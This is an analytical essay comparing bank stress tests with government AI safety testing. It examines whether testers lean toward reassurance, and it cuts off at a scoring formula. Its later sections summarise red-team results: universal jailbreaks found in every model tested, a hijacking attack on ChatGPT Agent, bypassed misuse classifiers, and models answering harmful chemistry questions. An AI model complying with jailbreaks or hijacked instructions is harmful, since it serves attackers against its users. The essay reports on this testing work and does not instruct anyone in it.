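The falls in capital were similar partly because of how the Bank chose the 2021 scenario. In 2020 it had run a reverse stress test, which starts from a loss and works back to a recession that would cause it. The Bank chose a loss of 5.2 points, the same as in 2019, and looked for economic paths that would produce it. One was a "double-dip" recession, which the 2021 scenario broadly followed. The Bank was open about this and described the 2021 test as a cross-check. Aikman thinks it reads more like an exercise in confirming a conclusion.

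The cross-check added some information, because the banks supplied detailed loan projections that the 2020 exercise had lacked. These lowered the estimated loan losses for 2020 to 2022 from £120 billion to £90 billion, and other items made up the difference. But both exercises left out a market breakdown, so the second could not correct any error this omission caused in the first. If the Bank's models understate losses in extreme recessions, a reverse test will need a more extreme recession to reach 5.2 points, which will make the banks look more resilient than they are.

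The Bank of England's *The results of the 2021 solvency stress test* (2021) puts the low point for Lloyds's capital ratio at 6.8% before any special action to protect its capital and 7.8% afterwards, against a reference rate of 7.7%. Officials had judged that Lloyds could realistically take those actions, which included cutting costs. Lloyds therefore passed by 0.1 percentage points, and the Bank did not require it to do anything in response. That margin is surely smaller than the error in a forecast of this kind, and a published range would have made that obvious.

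Aikman also compares the results with SRISK, a measure that estimates how short of capital banks would be after a severe fall in share prices. By this measure, the major British banks would have been £50–60 billion short if world share prices fell by 20% and banks needed capital worth 3.5% of their total assets. Much of the gap with the Bank's result may come from the starting point, because SRISK uses the market value of a bank's shares instead of the capital in its accounts. Suppose investors value the invented bank's shares at £50 million, and the crash cuts that by 40% to £30 million. With debts of £928 million, the bank would need about £33.5 million in capital, so it would be £3.5 million short. If the calculation started from the £72 million in its accounts, the same 40% fall would leave it with £9 million to spare.

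Investors may value a bank less because they suspect hidden losses, which a supervisor should want to know about, or simply because they expect low profits for years. Aikman grants that market measures are imperfect, and treats the gap as a hint that investors were worried about dangers missing from the test. The gap can't show that the banks were short by £50 billion.

### Are the banks simply stronger?

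British banks have much more capital than they used to. By the Bank of England's figures, their combined CET1 ratio was 4.3% in 2007, so a fall of 5.5 points would have wiped it out. The large banks also owe each other much less (£14 billion at the end of 2020, compared with at least £113 billion in 2008), so the failure of one would do less direct damage to the rest. Some assumptions in the 2021 test were also demanding, as the Bank made the banks keep lending through the recession and assumed no new government support.

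The 2016 test is probably the best evidence against Aikman. The Bank was both tester and supervisor then too, yet it found Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS), Barclays and Standard Chartered short of capital. RBS had to agree a plan to raise at least £2 billion, according to ShareCast News' *RBS fails stress tests, Barclays and StanChart stumble over hurdles*. RBS and Standard Chartered had also fallen short in 2015. A conflict of interest evidently did not stop officials from publicly failing large banks, though they also declared the whole system sound in both years.

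Management Solutions' *Stress testing in the UK banking system* reports that the banks' combined capital ratio fell from 12.6% to 8.8% in the 2016 test. That drop of 3.8 points was smaller than the 5.5-point drop in 2021. If the banks had started the 2021 test at 12.6%, they would have ended at about 7.1%, below the combined reference rate of 7.6%. The clean result in 2021 therefore owes a lot to extra capital. This doesn't show that a loss of 5.5 points was realistic for so deep a recession, which is mainly what Aikman doubts.

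Later tests have produced even more reassuring results. In the test the Bank published in 2023, the ratio fell by only 3.4 points in a broadly similar scenario. Sam Woods, the head of the Bank's supervisory arm, called the smaller fall "by far the most striking thing" about the results, according to City AM's *Bank of England says UK's big banks passed stress test*. In the United States, TwentyFour Asset Management's *US banks* (2026) notes that the fall of 1.6 points in the Fed's 2026 test was the smallest in recent years. Either stronger banks or softer tests would produce this pattern.

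Defenders of the tests sometimes say that regulators deliberately make the scenarios extra harsh to offset models they know are too lenient. Aikman replies that this only makes the test look more like an exercise in reaching a chosen answer. Constant good news may also lead banks to take more risk and investors to pay less attention. Harsher scenarios don't make up for risks that the model leaves out. Suppose two banks hold identical loans, but one funds them with insured household deposits and the other with overnight borrowing from investors. In a model without runs, they lose the same amount in every recession, so a harsher scenario lowers both results without revealing which bank is in danger.

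Aikman's remaining evidence is a contrast with the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which tested banks around the world in October 2020 but does not supervise them. Aikman reports that about 30% of global systemically important banks fell below a CET1 ratio of 8% in the IMF's test. Two problems weaken the comparison. The IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report* (2020) charts this result by share of bank assets, so the figure may refer to banks holding 30% of the group's assets and not to 30% of the banks. Also, 8% was not a pass mark, and Lloyds passed the Bank of England's test despite falling below it.

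The IMF's estimated losses were not especially large either. In its adverse scenario, the average ratio worldwide fell by 3.9 points before allowing for special relief from regulators. This was less than in the British test, though the banks and the scenario were different. The IMF's model also left out funding runs and contagion between banks, and relied on cruder public data. Two IMF officials presenting the report said the global system had enough capital to withstand further shocks, according to Carrier Management (2020). But the IMF also drew attention to a "weak tail" of banks, holding 8.3% of the assets in its sample, that could fall below the legal minimum even with the relief. This at least mildly supports Aikman's view that an outsider finds it easier to publish bad news.

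None of this shows whether the 2021 result was right. The scenario did not happen, and in the real shock of 2020 central banks rescued the markets, so nobody saw how the banks would have fared without help. The accuracy of the results matters because regulators act on them. After its latest test, the Bank of England lowered its benchmark for the capital that banks should hold to around 13% of risk-weighted assets, according to AJ Bell's *BoE eases capital requirements for UK banks after latest stress test*.

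### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

An older American stress test was in place when the kind of downturn it was meant to prepare for arrived. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which Congress set up to support the mortgage market, buy home loans from lenders and guarantee investors against default. By mid-2008 they owned or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of mortgages. In 1992 Congress created a regulator for them, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), and told it to set a capital requirement using a stress test. OFHEO took almost a decade to write the rule, which came into force in 2002. That year, in a paper published in a series called Fannie Mae Papers, Joseph Stiglitz and two other economists concluded that the firms' risk of insolvency was "effectively zero" if they met the standard.

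Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac reported more than enough capital to pass the government's stress test in all 24 quarters up to June 2008. On 6 September the government declared them insolvent and took control, and the Treasury eventually put in $187.5 billion. *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) explains what went wrong.

Each quarter, OFHEO projected how the mortgages that the firms already held or guaranteed would perform over ten bad years. In this scenario, interest rates rose or fell sharply, and house prices followed the path they had taken in Texas and neighbouring states from 1984 to 1993. A statistical formula estimated the chance that each group of borrowers would default or repay early, based on factors such as the age of the loan, its size relative to the value of the house, and the chance that the house was now worth less than the debt. Each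 firm needed enough capital to stay solvent throughout, plus 30% for other risks.

OFHEO estimated the weights in this formula from loans made between 1979 and 1997. It never re-estimated them or added new variables, such as the credit scores that lenders had come to rely on. Meanwhile, borrowers' behaviour changed. In data from before 2000, people who had borrowed more than 90% of the value of their house were about four times as likely to default as those who had borrowed less than 60%. By the end of 2008, the ratio in newer data was 16.

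Frame and colleagues rebuilt the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about three-quarters of the firms' business. They gave OFHEO's formula the actual path of house prices and interest rates, so a mild scenario could not explain its errors. The formula predicted a two-year default rate of about 0.5% both at the end of 2007 and in 2008, but the actual rates were about 2% and 2.5%. When they re-estimated the formula's weights every quarter from the latest seven years of data, the errors during the housing crash fell by about half.

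They then ran OFHEO's ten-year scenario with the old and new formulas. The law already required the firms to hold capital of at least 0.45% of the loans they guaranteed, so the test could give a warning only by producing a higher figure:

| Formula | Capital needed at the time of the rescue | When the need first passed 0.45% |
|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's original | 0.51% | Third quarter of 2008 |
| Re-estimated every quarter | 1.7% | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
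| Re-estimated, with local unemployment, credit scores and other additions | 3.7% | Late 2007 |

The original formula would have raised the alarm in the quarter when the firms failed. Routine updating would have given about nine months' warning.

The house-price scenario was also too mild, with prices falling 11% from peak to trough when they actually fell almost 18%. Frame and colleagues do not blame OFHEO for this, since hardly anyone foresaw such a crash and a test severe enough to rule out any failure might cost more than it was worth. They are more critical of OFHEO's assumption that prices would rise by 2% over the first ten quarters, because borrowers are most likely to default in the first few years of a loan. With the actual path of prices and the fullest formula, the capital needed was already 0.67% in the third quarter of 2006, two years before the rescue.

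Even the improved formula had a serious flaw, because OFHEO tested only existing loans. More than half of the mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007, so a test run in 2005 could not have included them. The formula still implied that if the same crash had come two years earlier, the firms could have survived it with no capital at all, which the researchers find implausible. In 2002, Congress's auditors had advised OFHEO to leave out future loans, arguing that any estimate of them would be speculative.

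### Why OFHEO left the formula alone

The law required OFHEO to make the test public and specific enough for anyone with the data to repeat it, so OFHEO published every equation and weight. Its acting director, Mark Kinsey, told Congress in 1999 that the model could not be "a black box", because the firms had to be able to anticipate their capital requirements and investors had to be able to evaluate the model. As a result of this openness, any substantial change required another round of formal proposals and public comment. Frame and colleagues think the test became a compliance exercise, and the firms were free to take risks that the formula did not capture.

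OFHEO was also politically weak. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007, while their regulator depended on Congress for its budget every year. After OFHEO investigated Fannie Mae's accounts, a provision in the agency's initial 2005 budget would have withheld its money until the director was replaced. Frame and colleagues infer that staff were reluctant to make changes that might hurt the firms. This explanation fits the facts, but they have no record of an official deciding against an update for that reason.

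OFHEO's experience complicates Aikman's list. The regulator used its own formula, so it could not blame the firms' models, and it published far more about its methods than Aikman's critique calls for. The reassurance came largely from a formula that was set publicly and hard to change. This is relevant to the Fed's plan to seek comment on its models every year, which Barr opposes. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), the Democratic lawmakers Elizabeth Warren and Maxine Waters argued that the Fed's proposals would dismantle the testing system built after the financial crisis. However, the Fed is a much stronger regulator than OFHEO was, and an annual review could force it to revisit its models. The Fed received only five comments on its proposed 2026 scenarios, so consultation need not be a great burden. But loss models are more complicated than scenarios, and banks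 have more to gain by contesting them.

If OFHEO had warned in 2006 that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac needed more capital, enforcing the higher requirement would have meant making the firms shrink, charge more for their guarantees or raise a great deal of capital quickly. Frame and colleagues think any of these steps could have made mortgages much harder to get and possibly worsened the crisis. A regulator that expected these effects had another reason not to search hard for problems.

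## What could push government AI testers toward calling models safe

A weak bank reflects badly on its supervisor, which gives bank supervisors a reason to dislike bad results that AI testers mostly lack. AISI and CAISI do not oversee how companies build their models, so if a model turns out to be dangerous, the embarrassment falls mainly on its developer. But an AI tester may belong to a department that wants the industry to grow, and it may need a company's permission to test. Nobody has publicly shown that either body changed a finding to please a company or a minister. The worry about pressure on testers comes from these incentives and from what the American government has done with CAISI's results since June 2026.

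### Mandates and names

AISI is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also tries to attract AI companies to the country. In February 2025, the government announced that it was changing "Safety" in the institute's name to "Security". The press release was headed *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. (The Plan for Change is the government's list of main domestic goals.) The institute would focus on crime and national security, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In the same press release, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic, whose models AISI tests, on using AI in public services. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the institute's work would not change.

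People are more likely to adopt a technology they trust, so it is reasonable to link security with growth. But the link gives ministers the same two aims as a bank supervisor. They need a tester who finds real problems, and they would also like results that encourage people to use AI.

The American mandate to promote the industry is more explicit. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025), the new body would pay more attention to the potential of commercial AI while still evaluating safety and vulnerabilities. Lutnick said that CAISI would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation", as MeriTalk reported, and complained that earlier officials had used national security as a cover for regulation. The department also asked CAISI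 to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, which would make it awkward for CAISI to report that an American model is dangerous.

It is less clear how much the change affected the testing. FedScoop judged at the time that the centre's main role was "more or less the same". ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes the department's announcement, which listed finding threats in both US and foreign systems among the centre's tasks.

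On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" (White House, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, 2026). The stated reason was that the new term "more appropriately captures the promise, potential and rapidly advancing capabilities" of the technology (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026). By 28 October CAISI had changed its name again, almost certainly because of the order, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026).

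*Trump, CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) describes the new label as part of an effort by Trump and technology executives to improve AI's reputation. A government trying to do that would presumably welcome good news from its tester. But the order applied to the whole executive branch, so the name is poor evidence of any plan for the centre itself.

The centre's weak position is more worrying than its name. In April 2026 one director lost the job within days of starting. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*. Since then the head of its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has also been running the centre. According to an Associated Press (AP) story from November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026),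 the centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two former officials told the AP that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Critics fear that the White House could alter or tone down findings to suit the industry, while others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both are possible, but an office with no permanent head and little money will find it hard to insist on publishing findings that the White House would rather keep quiet.

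In June a House committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would also rename the centre again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation (House Science Committee, 2026).

### Testing by permission

AISI and CAISI test models before release because developers agree to let them, whereas a large American bank cannot decline the Fed's stress test. The American institute signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced three more, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, covering joint research and testing before and after release. CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit Lutnick's instructions and the administration's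 July 2025 AI Action Plan.

These agreements give CAISI broad access to AI models. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards weakened or removed, and testing can take place in classified settings and include experts from other agencies. But in the announcement reporting this work, NIST also describes CAISI as "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. government" for testing and research on commercial AI, a role that depends on companies continuing to cooperate with it.

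A tester that needs developers' permission to examine their models has a reason to soften its public reports even if it cares only about discovery. Suppose a developer submits four models a year, and one model in ten has a serious flaw that the developer will fix if told. If a blunt public report on one model leads the developer to stop cooperating for five years, the tester loses access to 20 models and misses about two flaws. A milder report, with the full findings sent privately to the developer, avoids that loss and may make the models safer, though the public learns less.

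This pressure mostly affects what the tester publishes. It doesn't have to weaken the search for flaws, since a developer that wants to fix its product has good reason to want them found. NIST lists voluntary product improvements among the purposes of the agreements. Still, a developer can limit the search, for example by giving access late or for only a few days.

AISI's early publications look roughly as this argument would predict. The AI Safety Institute (2024) reported from its first tests that simple prompts could immediately break the safeguards on language models, but it did not name the models, which spared individual companies criticism. In 2009, by contrast, American supervisors named every bank that fell short. AISI may have had an innocent reason for omitting the names, since the tests were demonstrations for a summit of government and company leaders, not formal evaluations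 of particular products.

Refusing a government test may also be risky for a developer. In June 2026 the American government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models for several weeks, so a company has some reason to fear the consequences of breaking with federal testers. The British government has much less power over American developers, which makes AISI more dependent on their goodwill. In this respect AISI is probably under more pressure than CAISI, although it has a larger budget and a more stable position.

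### Government tests in company announcements

When Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, its announcement said that the American and British institutes had jointly tested the model before release. The next sentence gave Anthropic's own conclusion that the model did not need stricter safeguards. Both statements were true, and Anthropic did not say that either government agreed with its conclusion, but a hurried reader could easily assume that they did.

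Reassuring the public was an aim of government testing from the beginning. According to the AI Safety Institute, when the leading developers agreed with governments to cooperate on testing, they also agreed on a shared objective of supporting public trust in AI safety. In its disclaimers, the institute gave no warranty that its feedback was accurate and took no responsibility for a company's decision to release a model. Few people who read a product announcement will have read those disclaimers.

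It is harder to show that such mentions influence the tester. They could do so by giving the tester a stake in the model's reputation. Once a company has told the public that AISI tested its model, AISI looks careless if the model is later found to be dangerous, so it has something like the bank supervisor's motive for avoiding bad news. There is no direct evidence that this has happened.

Developers seem to value government testing. OpenAI called for a stronger CAISI shortly before the dispute over publication in June 2026, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. OpenAI may have wanted someone to find its models' flaws, the credit that comes from a respected test, or both.

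Developers also have less reason than banks to fear some kinds of bad news. No bank wants a supervisor to announce that it is short of capital, but a report that a model is alarmingly good at finding software flaws also shows customers that the model is very capable. Anthropic itself drew attention to this ability when it initially limited its Mythos model to selected organisations that would use it to look for vulnerabilities. Reports of weak safeguards or of a model disobeying instructions have no such upside. If company pressure does distort public reports, it should therefore distort findings about safeguards and misbehaviour more than findings about capabilities.

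### Rivalry with China

The American government has asked for public criticism of Chinese models. In the AI Action Plan, it told CAISI to study whether these models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and to publish the results as appropriate. CAISI also published research on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In a June 2026 letter, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, praised that work for helping American businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

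CAISI has a clear incentive to report harsh findings about Chinese models, but that doesn't mean the findings are wrong or that it treats American models gently because they are American. DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download, so CAISI can test them without permission and has no relationship with the company to protect. It needs an agreement to test most of the leading American models before release. If CAISI's reports are harsher on DeepSeek than on OpenAI, either national rivalry or the difference in access could explain it.

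American models that anyone can download could help separate the two explanations, because CAISI doesn't need permission to test those either. If it published equally detailed criticism of them, access would be the better explanation, whereas rivalry would be the better one if CAISI found similar flaws in both groups but criticised only the Chinese models.

Rivalry could also make the American government more interested in the truth about its own models. NIST says one aim of the May agreements is to understand the state of international AI competition. A government that overestimates its lead, or fails to notice that a rival could exploit a weakness in American systems, may make serious mistakes. It therefore has a reason to want accurate results, though not necessarily to publish them.

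### Reasons to look for bad news

Most of these pressures would distort a verdict that a model is safe, but the AI Safety Institute (AISI) has declined to issue one. It wrote in 2024 that its goal was "not to designate any system as 'safe'". It explained that the field had virtually no established standards, so its tests could not fully assess a model's safety. It called itself a secondary check and not a regulator.

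Under this policy a test has no pass mark, so nobody gains from adjusting an assumption to make a result just pass, as a tester could with the invented bank. But the policy is also convenient for the tester, because an institute that never declares a model safe also never has to declare one unsafe, and later events cannot easily prove it wrong. The developer can still mention that the model was tested.

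China's tests do end in approval. Companies that offer the public AI services capable of influencing opinion must assess them and file them with the Cyberspace Administration of China before launch. A technical standard from February 2024 sets numerical pass marks. For example, in a sample of at least 1,000 test questions, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should not answer. This system is closer to a bank's hurdle rate than anything AISI or CAISI does. The regulator publishes lists of approved services and had approved 302 by the end of 2024. The standard mainly covers what a model says, including whether it undermines state power or the country's political values, so approval gives little information about whether the model could help someone attack a computer network. Companies also know the pass marks in advance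 and can train their models to meet them.

In the United States, the security agencies are probably the strongest force against false reassurance. The government uses AI and is also a target for people who misuse it. Under Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, officials had 30 days to begin strengthening federal computer systems and to set up a clearinghouse that finds and fixes software flaws. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. An agency that defends networks suffers directly if a tester underestimates what a model can do, while bank supervisors rarely have so much at stake themselves.

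But the agencies' interest is narrow. The order's new benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model could do well on it and still deceive its users or help someone make a weapon. An intelligence agency may also want to keep what it learns to itself.

A tester may also get more money by finding danger. AISI described its evaluations as an early warning system, and a tester that never finds anything to warn about will struggle to defend its budget. Testers could therefore develop the opposite bias and exaggerate risks to justify their existence. The American evidence gives this idea little support so far. ABC News reported growing public anxiety about AI agents escaping control, yet CAISI's funding was still $10 million, and officials had stopped it from publishing the warnings that might have won it more.

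### What secrecy does to both aims

Much of the American testing now takes place out of public view. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), puts three agencies in charge of developing a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. They are the Treasury; the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and defends military networks; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects civilian networks. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, has only a consulting role.

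The same officials also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days. The government must protect the developer's confidential information and accept limits on disclosure. The developer and the government can then work together to choose the partners who get the model early. Under the order, none of this authorises a mandatory licence for new models.

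A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while they put the order into effect. Gizmodo's summary of the report names Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of those officials. CAISI could still test models and share results inside the government.

It isn't clear why officials wanted the pause. They were worried about people using advanced models for cyber-attacks or biological weapons, and detailed reports might have helped attackers. There was also a bureaucratic fight, because some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Officials could have had either reason without wanting to hide bad news about American companies, but the pause still hides it. The pause also hides good news, so it was an odd choice if the government mainly wanted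 to reassure people.

In the letter, Budd asked Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to let CAISI publish again "to the extent possible". Budd argued that open findings help other researchers and companies build better tests, and that CAISI had become a trusted resource for developers. Budd accepted that the NSA should be involved. Budd defended openness largely as a way to keep America's lead in AI, which suggests that national rivalry can sometimes favour publishing.

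The centre had still not resumed its reports in November, according to ABC News. It had, however, helped the company Scale AI develop DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale released in October. The models Scale tested often recognised that a question could have harmful uses and answered it anyway. But a company's report on a joint project is a poor substitute for the government's own reports on particular models.

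The administration has also kept the rules secret. The White House said it had finalised the voluntary framework on 1 August. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) complains that the White House has not revealed what the framework contains, which companies take part or what legal authority it relies on. Allen works for Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that sued for the documents on 1 September. CBS News found that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. The administration reached an agreement with the nonprofit that month, but in November it declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

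Some secrecy helps discovery. AISI keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can manipulate the tests. Barr makes the same argument for keeping the Fed's loss models private. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that models learn widely distributed tests, so the government needs questions the models have never seen. Developers may also share more sensitive material with a tester who won't publish it. A tester who reports only to the government has less reason to fear the public's reaction, as Goodhart suggested about private bank tests.

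Keeping the results secret as well makes discovery harder. Outside researchers can't spot mistakes in a test they know nothing about, and the tester loses the public pressure that might make a developer act on a finding. OFHEO made its model public and then found it hard to change, so openness doesn't guarantee a good test. But because the model was public, Frame and colleagues could later work out what had gone wrong. Nobody outside the American government can do the same for a classified benchmark.

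A secret test also does little to reassure people. Suppose 20 of every 100 new models have some dangerous ability, and a test catches 18 of them and never flags a harmless one. The test clears 82 models, two of which are dangerous, so an official who knows how good the test is can put the chance that a cleared model is dangerous at 2/82, or about 2%.

Suppose a member of the public knows only that the government tested the model, and thinks it equally likely that the test works as described and that officials let every model through. On average, this person expects 11 dangerous models among those cleared, halfway between two and 20, along with all 80 harmless ones. A clean result therefore lowers their estimate of the risk from 20% to 11/91, or about 12%, while the official's falls to 2%. Most of the reassurance is lost because outsiders can't check the test. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's theory,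 too, the sender can persuade people only because those people know how the test works.

The government may end up approving models in practice without ever calling them safe. The order rules out a licence, but Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. After the forced withdrawals in June, people may assume that any powerful model still on sale has satisfied the government. A certificate would at least show what the government had tested and what standard the model had met. If such a model later causes serious harm, officials can truthfully say they never certified it.

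## What government AI testers have reported

We would expect government testers who mainly want to reassure people to publish mostly results that show no problems, describe flaws in soft language and treat models from their own country leniently. If their main aim is to discover problems, we would expect them to publish results that companies and ministers would rather not see, and developers to then fix the flaws.

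A report that a model is good at hacking can also advertise the model, so findings of weak safeguards are better evidence that a tester is trying to discover problems rather than reassure. Even those findings could reflect the tester's wish for a bigger budget. Repairs are stronger evidence, because a company is unlikely to rebuild part of its product over a trivial flaw.

### AISI's tests of safeguards

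AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of research on more than 30 of the most advanced AI systems and covers models released up to October 2025. AISI's experts posed as attackers and looked for universal jailbreaks, attacks that get a model to answer many kinds of harmful request. They found one for every system they tested. The answers they extracted were almost as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

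AISI also reported progress. It timed how long an expert needed to get each of two leading systems, released six months apart, to help with biological misuse. One took 10 minutes, because a publicly known weakness still worked. The other took more than seven hours, because the expert had to develop a new attack. AISI describes this as a 40-fold difference, though seven hours is still only one working day. The comparison also covers just two systems, in one of the areas that companies defend most heavily. AISI warns that the apparent pace of progress depends on which systems and kinds of misuse one measures, and basic jailbreaks that anyone can find still worked on some recent systems.

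To check whether safeguards improve automatically as models become more capable, AISI compared models' scores on a standard science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in resistance. AISI concluded that safeguards depend mostly on how much effort a company puts into them.

AISI's summary introduces the results with a mild heading, "Model safeguards are improving, but vulnerabilities remain", even though the attackers had a 100% success rate. Below the heading, AISI states plainly that it found vulnerabilities in every system, so a reader who gets that far will not be misled.

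AISI did not name the system whose safeguards were broken in 10 minutes, explaining that it did not aim to compare particular models or developers. The research organisation FAR.AI has shown that a tester can make such comparisons. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to break their safeguards. The safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for under $300.

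Because AISI didn't name the models, customers can only judge every developer by the average, which benefits the weak ones. Naming the weakest model would show attackers which one to target, so AISI may have had a good reason for withholding the names, but it also meant that no company had to answer for its result.

### Flaws that OpenAI and Anthropic fixed

The most detailed evidence of repairs comes from the companies. On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described what the American and British testers had found in their systems.

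OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes an attack on ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on a person's behalf. CAISI had early access to the product and tested it again after its release in July. Its team found two new security flaws but at first thought OpenAI's other protections made them useless to an attacker. If the team had stopped there, it would have reported that the flaws were harmless. After more work, the team combined the flaws with a method of hijacking AI agents, and the attack succeeded about half the time. A skilled attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where they were logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

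In May 2025, AISI began working with OpenAI on safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave the testers prototypes, the written reasoning of the internal models that it uses to detect misuse, and versions of its models with some protections removed. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The two teams met about once a week. AISI would break a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and AISI would try again.

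The testing produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI changed the product's configuration, corrected how it enforced its policies and retrained some of the classifiers, which are programs that screen for harmful content. By the end, AISI judged the safeguards substantially stronger. Its experts could still find universal attacks, but only with sophisticated methods that set off many warnings. OpenAI would therefore probably have banned a real attacker before the attack was ready.

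Anthropic had a similar experience with the classifiers that protect Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. According to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), government testers found a way to bypass early versions entirely, which the company patched. They also built a universal jailbreak that exposed a deeper weakness, and Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of just blocking that one attack. The testers had recently built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective one, and Anthropic was still using the result to improve its defences.

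These accounts are strong evidence of discovery because they describe serious flaws in American products that developers then repaired. But the companies decided what to disclose. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), which appeared two weeks later, contains no findings of its own and refers readers to the companies' posts. In *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, AISI likewise welcomed the companies' decision to share what they had learned. In 2009, by contrast, bank supervisors announced Bank of America's shortfall themselves, before the bank had raised the money.

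A company has little reason to write about a flaw that it could not fix or chose to ignore, but a repaired flaw is good publicity. OpenAI wrote that partnerships of this kind "strengthen confidence in the security of our systems", and it is probably right. Discovery and reassurance support each other here, but only for flaws that companies want to publicize.

### Chinese and American models on the same tests

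CAISI has been much more willing to publish flaws in Chinese models under its own name. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* came out in the same month that CAISI left OpenAI and Anthropic to describe flaws in their own systems. The tone also differed, with the trade publication GovConExec quoting an official who said the results showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted".

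American models did take the same tests. As TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* explains, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. It has since assessed at least three more Chinese models against American ones:

| Chinese models | American models compared | Ability | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
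| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 (2025) | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Best American model solved over 20% more tasks | DeepSeek answered 94% of jailbreak prompts, American models 8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (May 2026) | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | About eight months behind | No results published |
| GLM-5.2 (mid-2026) | Several reference models | Similar to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier | Mixed |
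| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Leading models, unnamed | 32.2% on cyber tests, against an average of 76.2% | Assessment of cyber abilities only |

The 8% figure for American models in the 2025 test seems to conflict with AISI's claim that it broke every system. The results probably differ because CAISI used jailbreak prompts that were already public. Developers can train their models to resist known attacks, while AISI's experts build new ones for each system they test. CAISI's figure therefore fairly compares DeepSeek with its rivals, but it overstates how safe the American models are against a determined expert.

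The comparison might also be unfair if the American models had extra protection. TechRepublic reports that CAISI ran the models from their weights, the files of numbers that make up a model, but this can't be true of GPT-5 or Opus 4, because their developers keep the weights private. The developers' online services could have blocked some attacks that DeepSeek's models received without screening. But gpt-oss is an American model that anyone can download, and TechRepublic puts the American models' compliance at between 5% and 12%. If that range includes gpt-oss, most of the gap with DeepSeek must come from the models themselves.

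CAISI took more visible care over its next DeepSeek evaluation. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, it chose its nine benchmarks before seeing the results, kept some of the questions private and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. It then combined the scores with a formula from educational testing, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions:

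p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

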